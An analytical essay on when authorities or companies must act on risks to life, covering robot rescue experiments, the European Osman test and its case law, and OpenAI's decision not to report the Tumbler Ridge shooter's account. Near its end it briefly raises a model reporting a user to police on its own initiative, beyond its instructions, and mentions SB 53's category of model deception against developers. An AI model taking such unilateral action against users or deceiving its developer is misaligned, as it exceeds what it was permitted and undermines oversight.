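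A tie-breaking rule alone would not have been enough. A's program recalculated every half-second, with no memory of its earlier choices. Winfield and colleagues considered this an advantage because it corrected errors in the predictions. But if A had tossed a coin every half-second, it could have turned back and forth as before. It needed to toss the coin once and then keep going unless something important changed. Asimov describes this solution in a later novel, *The Robots of Dawn*, whose robots choose at random between two equal harms and then stick to the choice.

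In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the decision program so that they could check it with a model checker, which examines every possible run of a program. They replaced the arena with a 25-square grid that had a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The new program ranked humans above robots. It first discarded any action worse for the humans than another available action, and considered the robot's own safety only among the remaining actions.

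Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a human never fell into the hole if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to that human. They could not prove that no human would ever fall, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. The robot's rules did not rank either human above the other, but it never had to choose between them, because whenever both were in danger the hole blocked its way to one. The new version was easier to verify, but the original dilemma remained. Two years later, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given robots even limited moral principles.

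People are usually better than A at breaking ties. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser pointed out that a shopper facing identical cans of soup takes one without having a reason to prefer it. A rescuer who can save only one of two strangers can do the same. Tossing a coin gives each stranger an equal chance, and neither could reasonably ask for more, though the rescuer might still feel that she owes an explanation to the one she doesn't save.

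### Four remedies

People who fear paralysis can set a default action, a deadline for deciding or a cap on their total effort. They can also judge a rule by how it works as a general policy, without asking in each case whether following it is best. These remedies help with different problems:

| Remedy | Every act is risky | Too many duties | Every course is forbidden | Equal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
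| default action | only if the rule exempts it | no | only if the rule exempts it | yes |
| deadline | no | saves some time | no | yes, with a default or a coin |
| cap on effort | no | yes | no | no |
| rules as policies | yes | yes | yes, if the policy compares risks | yes, if it includes a tie-break |

Doing nothing is a poor default for a duty to prevent harm, because it lets the agent escape the duty by being undecided. The caretaker's default should be a cheap measure that he can easily undo, such as putting a rope around the crack. A rule against every risk would forbid even the rope, because someone could trip over it, so the caretaker also needs permission to use the default.

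A deadline for deciding should depend on how much further thought is likely to help. Leaving the walkway open for a day adds about $27 of expected harm. If another day of comparing repairs would probably save less than that, the caretaker should stop comparing and choose the best one he has found. A had the opposite problem, since it reached a decision every half-second and needed a rule against reconsidering.

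A cap works best if he first does the jobs that remove the most expected harm per hour. Suppose he has 12 hours left this week. Salting the stairs takes 2 hours and removes $3,000 of expected harm, mending a handrail takes 10 hours and removes $6,000, and checking old wiring takes 12 hours and removes $7,000. He should do the first two and tell the owner about the wiring, since that danger remains when he reaches the cap. If a child falls into a pond after his 12 hours are used up, he must still pull her out, so the cap needs an exception for grave emergencies that he can resolve in a few minutes.

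This cap is easier to defend than a risk budget because it does not count past dangers that caused no harm. The time and money a rescuer has already spent are real losses, and it is reasonable to count them in deciding how much more she must do.

The most general remedy is to judge rules as policies. Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), argues that people should follow the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected results, counting the burden of teaching it and living by it. A code that demanded every spare hour would be so hard to teach and keep that a milder one would probably do more good. A code that banned every risk would forbid even driving an ambulance. A code can also state in advance which risks to compare and when to toss a coin, so that nobody has to settle these questions during an emergency.

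A policy can improve everyone's prospects and still seem to wrong the person it kills, as in the town with the ruthless ambulance. People who believe in constraints would want to restrict which policies are eligible. Following a good policy can also be a mistake in a particular case. Suppose all caretakers agree to inspect their walkways once a year and repair any crack wider than a pencil. If one of them sees a narrow crack spreading a week after his inspection, he should not wait another year. The policy can include an exception for clear new evidence, but then he has to judge for himself what counts as clear.

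## The legal test of a real and immediate risk to life

Police forces hear about far more threats than they could guard against, and most come to nothing. Since 1998, European human rights law has had a rule for deciding when the police must act. The rule is based on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." Without a limit, this duty would require a state to respond to every danger.

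The limit comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). Under the Osman test, a state breaches its duty to protect someone from another person's crimes if all of these conditions hold:

- The authorities knew of the danger, or ought to have known of it, at the time.
- The risk to life was real.
- The risk was immediate.
- It threatened an identified person or people.
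- The authorities had powers that might reasonably have averted the danger, and failed to use them.

The first condition includes constructive knowledge, which means it is also met if the authorities should have known of the risk but didn't. The British government had argued that a state should be responsible only for gross negligence or wilful disregard of life. The Court rejected this standard as too rigid to give people practical protection.

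The Court did not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "real", nor did it define "immediate". A threatened family counts as identified, but people a violent man might happen to meet do not. *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens’ Lives?* (Briggs, 2021) reports that later rulings also cover some groups, such as the people living around a dangerous site. The duty is to make a reasonable attempt, which need not succeed.

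The Court gave several reasons why not every claimed risk creates a duty. Policing is difficult, human behaviour is unpredictable, and the police have to choose how to use limited resources, so the duty must not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden". The police must also respect the rights of the people they suspect.

These reasons resemble the burden *B* in Hand's formula, but the Osman test sets the same threshold for every precaution, however small its burden. Under the test, a risk that is not real and immediate creates no duty to post a guard or even to make a telephone call.

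### The teacher and the Osman family

Paul Paget-Lewis taught at a London school and became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. He gave the boy money, photographed him and followed him home. He also harassed Leslie Green, a friend of Ahmet's whom he blamed for coming between them. The warning signs accumulated for about a year:

| Date | What happened | How the Court assessed it |
|---|---|---|
| March to May 1987 | The school met the police five times. Sexual graffiti about the boys appeared nearby, their school files vanished, and Paget-Lewis changed his surname to Osman. | His behaviour was disturbing, but nobody had suggested that Ahmet's life was in danger. |
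| May to November 1987 | Someone threw a brick through the Osmans' window, burst their car tyres, smashed its windscreen and jammed their front door lock with glue. | None of this threatened life, and no evidence pointed to Paget-Lewis. |
| 7 December 1987 | His car hit a van carrying Leslie. The van's driver recalled him saying that in a few months he would be "doing life". | If he did it on purpose, his target was probably Leslie. |
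| 15 December 1987 | He told education officials that he would not carry out a massacre at a school but would see the deputy head, Mr Perkins, at home. | Any threat was more likely to concern Mr Perkins than the Osmans. |

On 17 December, officers went to his house to arrest him for criminal damage, but he was out teaching at another school. The police put his name on their national computer but made no other active effort to find him. In January he stole a shotgun. On 7 March 1988 he shot and killed Ahmet's father, Ali Osman, and wounded Ahmet. He then drove to Mr Perkins's home, where he wounded Mr Perkins and killed his son. When the police arrested him, he asked why they had not stopped him, since he had given them "all the warning signs".

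According to the case summary *Osman v. United Kingdom*, the Court found no breach of the right to life by seventeen votes to three. The majority could not identify a decisive stage at which the police knew, or should have known, that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk. A psychiatrist had seen Paget-Lewis three times without finding him mentally ill. The Court also doubted that searching his home or seeking his detention in hospital would have stopped him, and it accepted that the police had to presume him innocent.

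Judge De Meyer (1998), dissenting with two colleagues, thought that by December the police could hardly have doubted that something worse was coming. He pointed out that the police had not looked for Paget-Lewis at his school before he disappeared. A detective had written that nobody doubted who was behind the vandalism, though there was no evidence to prove it.

The majority's strongest point is that Paget-Lewis had never threatened to kill any of the Osmans. Its method is less convincing because it looked for one decisive stage and gave little weight to the pattern, much as the caretaker could dismiss a collapse by considering each bracket separately. The majority also made its own test harder to meet. The test requires measures that might reasonably have averted the risk, but the majority excused the police partly because nobody could say that the measures would have worked.

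### A 5% risk of suicide

The duty can also require a state to protect people from themselves, and British courts developed the meaning of "real" and "immediate" in a case about suicide. In April 2005 Melanie Rabone, a 24-year-old who had recently tried to kill herself, was a voluntary patient in a psychiatric hospital. A doctor let her go home for two days although her parents were worried, and she killed herself the next day.

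In *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had breached its duty to protect a psychiatric patient's life. An expert had estimated her risk of suicide at about 5% on the day she left the hospital, 10% on the next day and 20% on the day after that. Lord Dyson accepted that even the 5% risk was real, because it was substantial rather than remote or fanciful.

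A risk of 5% on a single day is far larger than most of those discussed so far. The ruling establishes that 5% is enough, but not whether 1% or 0.1% would be. Hand's formula would set a much lower threshold. If keeping her for two more days had cost $2,000, including the burden on her, a risk of 1 in 5,000 would have justified it.

Lord Dyson adopted a description of an immediate risk as "present and continuing". The danger must exist when the authorities fail to act, but death need not be moments away. For example, a man who swallows a slow poison is in present danger from the moment he swallows it. This definition removes much of the confusion between how soon the harm will occur and how soon someone must act.

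### Violence that comes in cycles

In domestic violence, attacks weeks apart can be part of one continuing danger. On 22 May 2012 an Austrian woman, Senay Kurt, filed for divorce and told the police that her husband had choked and raped her three days earlier. Since March he had threatened every day to kill her, to kill their children in front of her, or to commit other violence. He had a conviction for injuring her in 2010, and both children told the police that he slapped them.

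The same day, the police questioned the whole family, photographed the wife's injuries and found no gun registered to the husband. They took his keys and barred him from the family home and her parents' home for two weeks. The prosecutor opened a case against him but did not detain him. Nobody told the children's school. Three days later the husband went there and asked a teacher if he could speak to his son alone. The teacher, who knew nothing about the family's problems, agreed. The husband shot the boy, who later died, and then killed himself.

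Ms Kurt complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Austria should have held her husband in custody. In 2019 a Chamber of seven judges unanimously found no breach. In his concurring opinion (*Case of Kurt v. Austria, Concurring Opinion of Judge Hüseynov*, 2019), one of the seven, Judge Hüseynov, accepted the result but criticised the use of the ordinary Osman test. Domestic violence is often a continuing practice of abuse, so he thought the duty should begin once a risk to life is present, even if it is not imminent. He quoted Judge Pinto de Albuquerque's view that by the stage of an immediate risk "it is often too late for the State to intervene".

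His proposal is close to the UK Supreme Court's earlier reading of "immediate" as "present and continuing". It is a good answer to a court that would wait for the next attack to begin before calling a risk immediate. But it would not have settled Ms Kurt's case, because the main dispute was whether her son was in mortal danger at all, and Hüseynov himself thought a breach would have been hard to establish.

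### Kurt before the Grand Chamber

The Grand Chamber, a larger panel that rehears a few important cases, used the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kurt v. Austria* (2021) to explain how the test applies to domestic violence. The authorities must respond to a complaint at once and assess whether anyone's life is in danger. The assessment has to be:

- autonomous and proactive, which means that officials ask their own questions and collect information from other agencies instead of relying only on the victim's view of the danger
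- comprehensive, which means that it covers the known risk factors and every potential victim, including the children.

Officials should also record the assessment and share information about the risk with people, such as teachers, who regularly see those in danger. Officials therefore ask questions before they have a duty to take protective measures, as in the example of the detector that flagged possible killers.

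The judges declined to define "immediate" precisely, but they accepted that it has a more flexible meaning in domestic violence. Attacks often become more frequent and severe, which can make the next one foreseeable even if nobody can predict its time or place. They cited *Opuz v. Turkey*, which involved six reported episodes of violence and a husband who was wandering around the property with knives and guns. Some campaigners had asked the Court to replace "immediate risk" with "present risk", but it kept the original wording.

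The Court then found no breach by ten votes to seven, according to its summary of *Kurt v. Austria* (2021). The majority reasoned that the husband's main target had been his wife, that he had used threats against the children to frighten her, and that nothing suggested a danger at school. It seemed unlikely to the majority that he would obtain a gun and kill his son there. Telling the school would have been desirable in retrospect, but Austrian law did not provide for it and the majority did not think the known risk required it.

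The seven dissenters accepted the principles but disagreed about the facts. The police had not separately assessed the danger to the children, although the father had explicitly threatened to kill them. They had checked the firearms register but had not asked Ms Kurt whether her husband had an unregistered weapon. The order barred him from two homes but not from the school, even though the danger he posed was not limited to those homes.

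The dissenters also cited research on strangulation. In some places the risk of homicide was seven times higher among people whose partners had strangled them, and 43% of women killed in domestic assaults had been strangled by their partner in the previous year. Strangulation is clearly an important warning, but like the detector's flag, it is a better reason to ask questions than to predict a murder. If the risk were otherwise 1 in 10,000, a sevenfold increase would raise it to about 1 in 1,400.

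The dissenters have the better argument about the school. If a call to the headteacher costs $50 and would halve the risk to a child, Hand's formula requires it once that risk exceeds 1 in 100,000. Even if the intrusion on the father's privacy counts as another $4,950, the threshold is only 1 in 1,000. The majority looked for a discernible risk of death serious enough to trigger the whole duty, so the low cost of the call could not lower the threshold. The killer's choice of place was hard to foresee, but warning the school would not have required predicting exactly what he would do.

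Although the result was disputed, later rulings have upheld the principles. *Kurt t. Oostenrijk (EHRM, 62903/15)*, a case note on the judgment, lists four, against Georgia (twice), Russia and Bulgaria, that confirmed within about a year that the test must take account of the particular context of domestic violence.

### Strict courts and the rights of suspects

Briggs argues that judges call Article 2, the right to life, one of the most fundamental provisions in the Convention, yet make the duty very hard to enforce. British claimants must show that the victim was identifiable and that the state had the necessary knowledge, and then persuade judges who are reluctant to question official decisions. In his view, the duty now applies in extremely few circumstances.

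One of Briggs's examples is *Kotilainen v Finland*. A 22-year-old man lawfully bought a gun, praised footage of an American school shooting online and posted a video in which he imitated an earlier Finnish gunman. The police suspected he might attack a school, but the Strasbourg judges held that his eventual victims were not identifiable beforehand. Briggs also mentions homeless people during winter storms, who may face an obvious danger but live too far apart to count as an identifiable group.

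His examples support the criticism that the test is narrow, but other evidence in his article is more mixed. Few cases fail because the victim was not identifiable, and British courts have twice applied the duty in situations that the Strasbourg court had not yet considered, including Rabone's. In the Finnish case, the judges relied instead on a separate duty to regulate guns, which continues after an owner has received a gun. States can therefore have a duty to protect people they cannot identify, but under a different rule.

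Briggs thinks the fear of overburdening the police is exaggerated because the duty only requires a reasonable attempt. This argument is convincing for a telephone call or a shelter that a city can easily open, but less so for armed protection. Suppose 1,000 people a year receive threats as serious as those in a typical harassment case, one of them will die without a guard, and guarding each person costs $50,000. Guarding them all to save that one life would cost $50 million, and the officers would be unavailable for other victims.

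Suspects' rights are a separate reason for caution. Under the Convention, police may detain someone to prevent a crime only if they can point to a concrete offence, with a particular victim, place and time. In Kurt, the court noted that it had allowed such detention only for very short periods, such as four hours in one case and eight in another. Detention before trial may last longer, but it requires reasonable suspicion that the person has already committed an offence. The danger that he will commit another can then be a reason to keep him in custody.

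This puts an important limit on the flexible meaning of "immediate". A pattern of escalating violence can require the state to protect a woman even if nobody knows when the next attack will come, but the same uncertainty may prevent the police from detaining her husband merely to stop it. They would have to use milder measures, such as a barring order, or detain him for what he has already done. Prosecutors suspected Ms Kurt's husband of rape, so detaining him on that ground was at least worth considering. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Kurt v Austria* notes that the Court rejected the argument for custody by relying on the Austrian courts' finding that leaving him free was lawful.

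Eight of the judges in the majority added that protective measures can provoke an attack, and that even experienced officers find it difficult to make accurate predictions. They also thought that violence between parents should not by itself justify ending a parent's contact with a child. These are good reasons to choose measures carefully, but much weaker reasons not to ask a mother whether her husband has a gun.

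### Immediacy and climate change

Climate change is hard to fit to the test because the danger builds up over decades, threatens whole populations and comes from countless sources. In a 2018 case that Briggs discusses, a British judge declined to examine the government's climate policy closely, reasoning that ministers have wide discretion over it.

The Dutch Supreme Court was bolder in *State of the Netherlands v Urgenda* (2019). Urgenda, an environmental foundation, wanted the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. The court held that a risk is "immediate" under Article 2 if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm may materialise only in the longer term. It also held that the duty can protect a population as a whole, and that the state's small share of global emissions did not excuse it. The court upheld an order to cut Dutch emissions to at least 25% below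 their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

The court's reading accounts for the fact that the chance to prevent a harm can pass before the harm occurs. Greenhouse gases accumulate and last for a very long time, so a government that waits until heat or floods are killing people will have missed many of its chances to prevent those deaths. But under this reading a risk need only threaten people directly, so "immediate" adds little to "real" and loses most of the effect it had in Osman.

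The Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber took a more cautious approach in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), which an association of older Swiss women brought because heatwaves are especially dangerous to them. It wrote that, for climate change, a real and immediate risk may mean a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life", and that the threat must have some closeness to the harm, both in substance and in time. The court therefore kept some time limit but did not say how long it is.

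The judges left open whether Article 2 covered the association's complaint, so they did not have to apply the new wording. They found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had breached Article 8, which protects private and family life. Its climate laws had serious gaps, including the lack of a carbon budget, a limit on the total emissions it would allow. The judges enforced a general duty to have adequate laws and targets. This suits climate change better than a duty designed for a threat from an armed man, because nobody has to predict the death of a particular woman.

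In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the Court applied the newer language to Article 2. Criminal groups had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades in part of Campania, a region in southern Italy. Almost three million people lived in the affected municipalities. The Court found a sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable risk to life, and accepted that it could be called imminent. Residents did not have to prove that the pollution had caused any particular illness, and scientific uncertainty about how it affected each of them did not excuse the state from protecting them.

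This differs greatly from the Osmans' case, where the court looked for a decisive stage. But here the pollution already existed and people were already breathing the smoke, so the ruling extends the test more clearly to slow harm from an existing source than to a danger that has yet to begin.

### What "immediate" still excludes

Under these rulings, a death need not be expected within days, and the authorities need not know exactly when it will happen. But a risk that will arise only after some further event may still fall outside the test. If a man has never been violent, the chance that he will become violent after a divorce several years from now is not a present risk to his wife. The wording in the Swiss case also would not easily cover people who will be born in the next century, because their deaths are too far in the future.

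This exclusion usually does little harm, because the authorities can still act once the danger has begun. It matters when their last chance to act comes earlier. Suppose a prisoner has sworn to kill his former partner when he is released in five years, and a police store is about to destroy the only evidence that could keep him in prison longer. Keeping the evidence would be very easy. A rule based on the last chance to act would require the police to keep it, but on Lord Dyson's reading they could argue that the risk to her will arise only when he is released. Her lawyer might reply that the danger is already present because he is determined to kill her. A court that accepted this reply would protect her, but the word "immediate" would then exclude very few risks.

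## Thresholds for reporting threats made to chatbots

The Osman test binds states, but a private company may be the only one that knows someone is thinking about violence. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would report a user to the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious harm to others. That June it banned a user over violent content but decided that her conversations did not meet this threshold. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

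### The account OpenAI banned

In a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence on 26 February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had banned a user's account but not referred it to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company did not refer the account because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

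The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18 at the time of the attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that she had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. Global News had not verified the newspaper's details when it published *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*, but OpenAI has confirmed that it banned her and decided not to call the police.

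Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. On 10 February she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school. She wounded at least 25 other people and killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) afterwards. The provincial government says OpenAI had to ask it for the RCMP's contact details two days after the attack.

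The outcome may make the June decision look worse than the evidence at the time justified. Nobody has shown that Van Rootselaar was already planning to attack the school when OpenAI banned her, or that the police would have stopped her if they had known about her conversations. Any criticism of the decision should rest on what OpenAI could see in June.

### From planning to risk

By the time O'Leary wrote, OpenAI had changed its criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, in work that began several months earlier. The new criteria take into account that users may plan violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June.

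OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) keeps the words "imminent and credible" and again says that a user need not have stated a target, means and timing. Trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and pass more serious cases on for deeper investigation. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

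The same conversations therefore did not meet one "credible and imminent" standard but would now meet another with almost the same wording. The main change is the evidence OpenAI requires. Reviewers may see no sign of planning unless the user writes about it, but they can infer a risk from a pattern of behaviour even if she never mentions a plan. O'Leary's letter also refers to a "potential risk of imminent violence", which is hard to apply literally because every risk is potential.

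A rule that required a stated target, weapon and date would be easier to apply consistently, and an outsider could check whether reviewers had followed it. But it would miss anyone who kept part of a plan private. The new rule gives reviewers more discretion, which makes it more important to know how they use it. OpenAI's April statement mentions "structured criteria" for the deeper investigation but does not list them.

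### Which condition failed in June

A threat is credible if it has a reasonable chance of being carried out. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province alleges reviewers considered the risk credible and recommended a referral. OpenAI's leaders allegedly declined because the case did not meet a "higher threshold" for threats that were both credible and imminent. If that is true, the missing condition was imminence. OpenAI says only that the case did not reach its threshold. Without data on how often such users become violent, nobody outside the company can estimate how likely violence was in June.

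The attack came eight months after the ban. A rule that required violence to be near would have excluded Van Rootselaar in June, even if reviewers had been sure she was dangerous, unless she had been about to attack someone then. Once OpenAI had closed her account, it had no particular reason to look at her case again, so June appeared to be its last good opportunity to warn anyone, however far off the violence was. Her second account gave it another opportunity, which it missed because it did not recognise her. Under British courts' reading of "immediate" as "present and continuing", the test would have been whether she was already a danger in June, not whether an attack was close.

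OpenAI's explanation points to the evidence as the reason, since OpenAI says that more flexible criteria would reverse the decision. But according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine Mother Jones reported later, in September, that the banned account had discussed attacking a famous real shopping mall. If so, Van Rootselaar had named a target. Reviewers might still have found no means or date, or thought that she was writing fiction.

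The account most likely failed the requirement for evidence of planning, since OpenAI says that relaxing this requirement would be enough to change the result. But the new rule can cover the same account only if "imminent" no longer means that reviewers must expect an attack soon. OpenAI therefore appears to have relaxed the immediacy condition too, while keeping the word "imminent".

### How many people a looser rule would report

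Accepting weaker evidence means reporting more harmless people. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate how many, but an invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that reviewers examine 10,000 violent accounts a year, that 10 of the users will each kill one person, and that telling the police would prevent half of these killings. If a death counts as a $10 million loss, a referral has the following value:

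| What the conversations contain | Accounts | Future killers | Expected harm prevented by each referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| a target, a weapon and a date | 100 | 5 | $250,000 |
| a worrying pattern but no stated plan | 1,900 | 4 | about $10,500 |
| violent talk and little else | 8,000 | 1 | $625 |

If each referral costs $20,000, counting police time and the fear and stigma for the user, only the first group is worth reporting. Reporting the second group too would identify four more killers but send the police to 1,896 harmless people. If discreet enquiries by trained officers cut the cost to $8,000 per referral, the second group would also be worth reporting. The right threshold for a company therefore depends partly on how the police respond to its reports.

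As in the detector example, a company can sort the second group further before it contacts the police. If a specialist could review each account for $500 and pick out the most worrying tenth, the police would receive 190 reports instead of 1,900. OpenAI's April statement describes a process like this. A slow review would be dangerous, though, if an attack were close.

OpenAI has released one relevant number, a total of more than 200 law enforcement referrals from July to September 2026, but it gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Lawyers for the victims' families have alleged that OpenAI stayed silent in 2025 because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*. The current rate is roughly 800 referrals a year, well short of thousands,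 so either the alleged fear was exaggerated or the new rule still sets a fairly high threshold for reporting.

The total does not show how many reports were useful. A better disclosure would include how many accounts reviewers examined, how often the police found a real danger and how many harmless users they questioned. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and then update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Brian McQuinn, a researcher at the University of Regina, wants to know whether anyone follows up on people companies have banned for threats. Such follow-up would help measure the cases a threshold misses.

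### The case for a duty to warn

Canada's privacy legislation says that a company "may" disclose personal information if it believes there is a risk of significant harm, which leaves the decision to the company. OpenAI's privacy policy for Canadian users also allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University, told Global News that AI developers should not be the judges of their own safety.

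Canadian ministers demanded changes but did not immediately propose a specific duty. Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence, said "all options are on the table". Marc Miller, the heritage minister, said the country needed legislation to make platforms behave responsibly, though he would not link a planned online safety bill to the shooting. OpenAI promised the ministers a direct contact point with Canadian police, which would speed up reports once the company had decided to make them.

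British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California on 21 September. The province claims in its complaint that one telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. It accuses the defendants of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and making a defective product. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has also asked for changes to Canada's Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for crimes connected with their technology.

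The argument about the call is strong if it means that OpenAI should have taken an easy step that might have helped, like the passer-by's call about the cracked walkway. But how easy the call was for OpenAI is not enough to show that it should have called, because a report to the police can seriously harm an innocent user, whereas the passer-by's call hurts nobody.

The province also alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the attacker's violent thoughts. If the province proves this, the case will be about contributing to harm as well as failing to prevent it. A company that helped create a danger has a stronger duty to deal with it than one that only heard about it. Eight American states similarly alleged in October that ChatGPT encourages dangerous behaviour and helps users plan violence, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on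 ChatGPT*.

Altman wrote in April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". His apology and O'Leary's statement about the new criteria are good evidence that the company now thinks it should have made a report. They do not establish that it had a legal duty to report in June 2025, and improving a rule after a disaster is not an admission that the old one was negligent.

### Surveillance, false alarms and trust

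The Canadian law professors Michael Geist and Robert Diab have warned that a duty to report could lead to surveillance, over-reporting and a loss of trust. Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer in Toronto, thinks "imminent" is an important threshold because a lower one could stigmatise people who pose no danger. She also accepts that too high a threshold can miss real threats, and says this may have happened here.

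The surveillance objection depends on what a company must know before it has a duty to report. If it must report only the threats it has already noticed, it can escape the duty by looking less carefully. McQuinn makes a similar point about technology companies that dismissed their safety staff: "If you don't know, then you can't be held responsible." If it must also report every threat it should have noticed, it has a reason to read far more of what people write. Limiting the duty to accounts that reviewers have already examined avoids most of this extra monitoring, but companies would also need to be required to maintain a reasonable system for detecting threats.

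OpenAI already examines enough conversations to draw complaints. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of private chats without consent. OpenAI cannot satisfy both these users and people who want it to find every potential killer.

Companies can report material on a large scale when it is easy to classify. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images, and they don't have to predict what the user will do next. A violent conversation is much harder to judge because the same words may come from a novelist, an angry teenager or someone preparing to kill.

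The worry about trust resembles Justice Clark's prediction that dangerous patients would hide their thoughts from therapists. People who stop confiding in a chatbot might lose less than patients who stop confiding in a therapist, but Paquin says that more and more people are using chatbots for mental health support. Some of them may have nobody else to talk to. A company can reduce the damage by explaining clearly what it reports and offering users help before calling the police. Nobody knows how many people would stop talking, which is a reason to measure the effect rather than assume it is trivial or decisive.

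### What the courts have and have not decided

The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported 30 new lawsuits in early September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed them on OpenAI's leaving mediation. By 18 November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI and Altman asked a federal court in California to dismiss them all.

Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that one victim's husband relied on the duty to protect that California has imposed on therapists since *Tarasoff*. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argued that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech, that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

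OpenAI's reply about therapists is persuasive as a reading of California's statute. The statute requires a reasonably identifiable victim even for therapists, and visitors to a mall would probably not qualify. The moral question remains open, as does whether some other rule of negligence applies. The court in *Tarasoff* relied on the relationship between therapist and patient, and a company that talks with a troubled teenager every day also has some relationship with her. But the company has much less power over her than the officers on Brownsea Island had over the young offenders, because closing her account does not control what she does.

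On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she ordered the parties to file largely unredacted versions of the complaints by 8 December, leaving out instructions for making weapons. She wrote that ChatGPT's responses to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems are a central issue. She ruled on public access to court records, not on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone or whether the allegations are true.

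Corley had also scheduled a hearing on 17 December about OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia. A move could affect which law applies and how much money a successful claimant receives. In September, the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over records of the user's conversations for an investigation into the company's use of personal data.

### An imminent risk under California's SB 53

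Paquin suggested that Canada could learn from SB 53, a California AI safety law passed in 2025. The law uses imminence differently from OpenAI. As enacted, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

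Under OpenAI's rule, the company does not report a threat unless it is imminent. SB 53 instead uses imminence to set how quickly a developer must report an incident it would have to report anyway. This is a better use of imminence, because a more distant danger usually leaves more time to investigate.

SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar, because a user's threat to shoot people is not a critical safety incident under the law. Those incidents include injuries or deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some kinds of deception by a model against its developer. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed or wounded about 35 people, so it would have fallen below that threshold even if the law covered shootings by users.

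Canada could still use the law's structure. For example, a company might have to report any credible threat of serious violence within 15 days, after a specialist had reviewed it, and an imminent one within 24 hours. Under that rule, OpenAI's reviewers would have had to decide in June 2025 only whether the threat was credible. The drawback is that the credibility test alone would have to exclude nearly all the harmless cases, because a threat would not need to be imminent to be reported.

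### What developers ask the models to do

Under OpenAI's rule, people decide whether to contact the police. The company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with violence, calm the situation and direct users to support. A model that could send messages might go well beyond refusing to help and report a user on its own initiative.

OpenAI's guidelines for its models, called the Model Spec, require a model to "try" to prevent imminent real-world harm and to refuse a request if the user signals an illicit intent, according to Tom's Hardware's account of British Columbia's complaint. The province objects that the guidelines also advised ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". In the versions published in 2025, trying to prevent harm meant warning the user about a danger and giving suitable advice. A model was not supposed to exceed its instructions or act against the user to prevent harm.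 OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an updated Model Spec on 29 October 2026.

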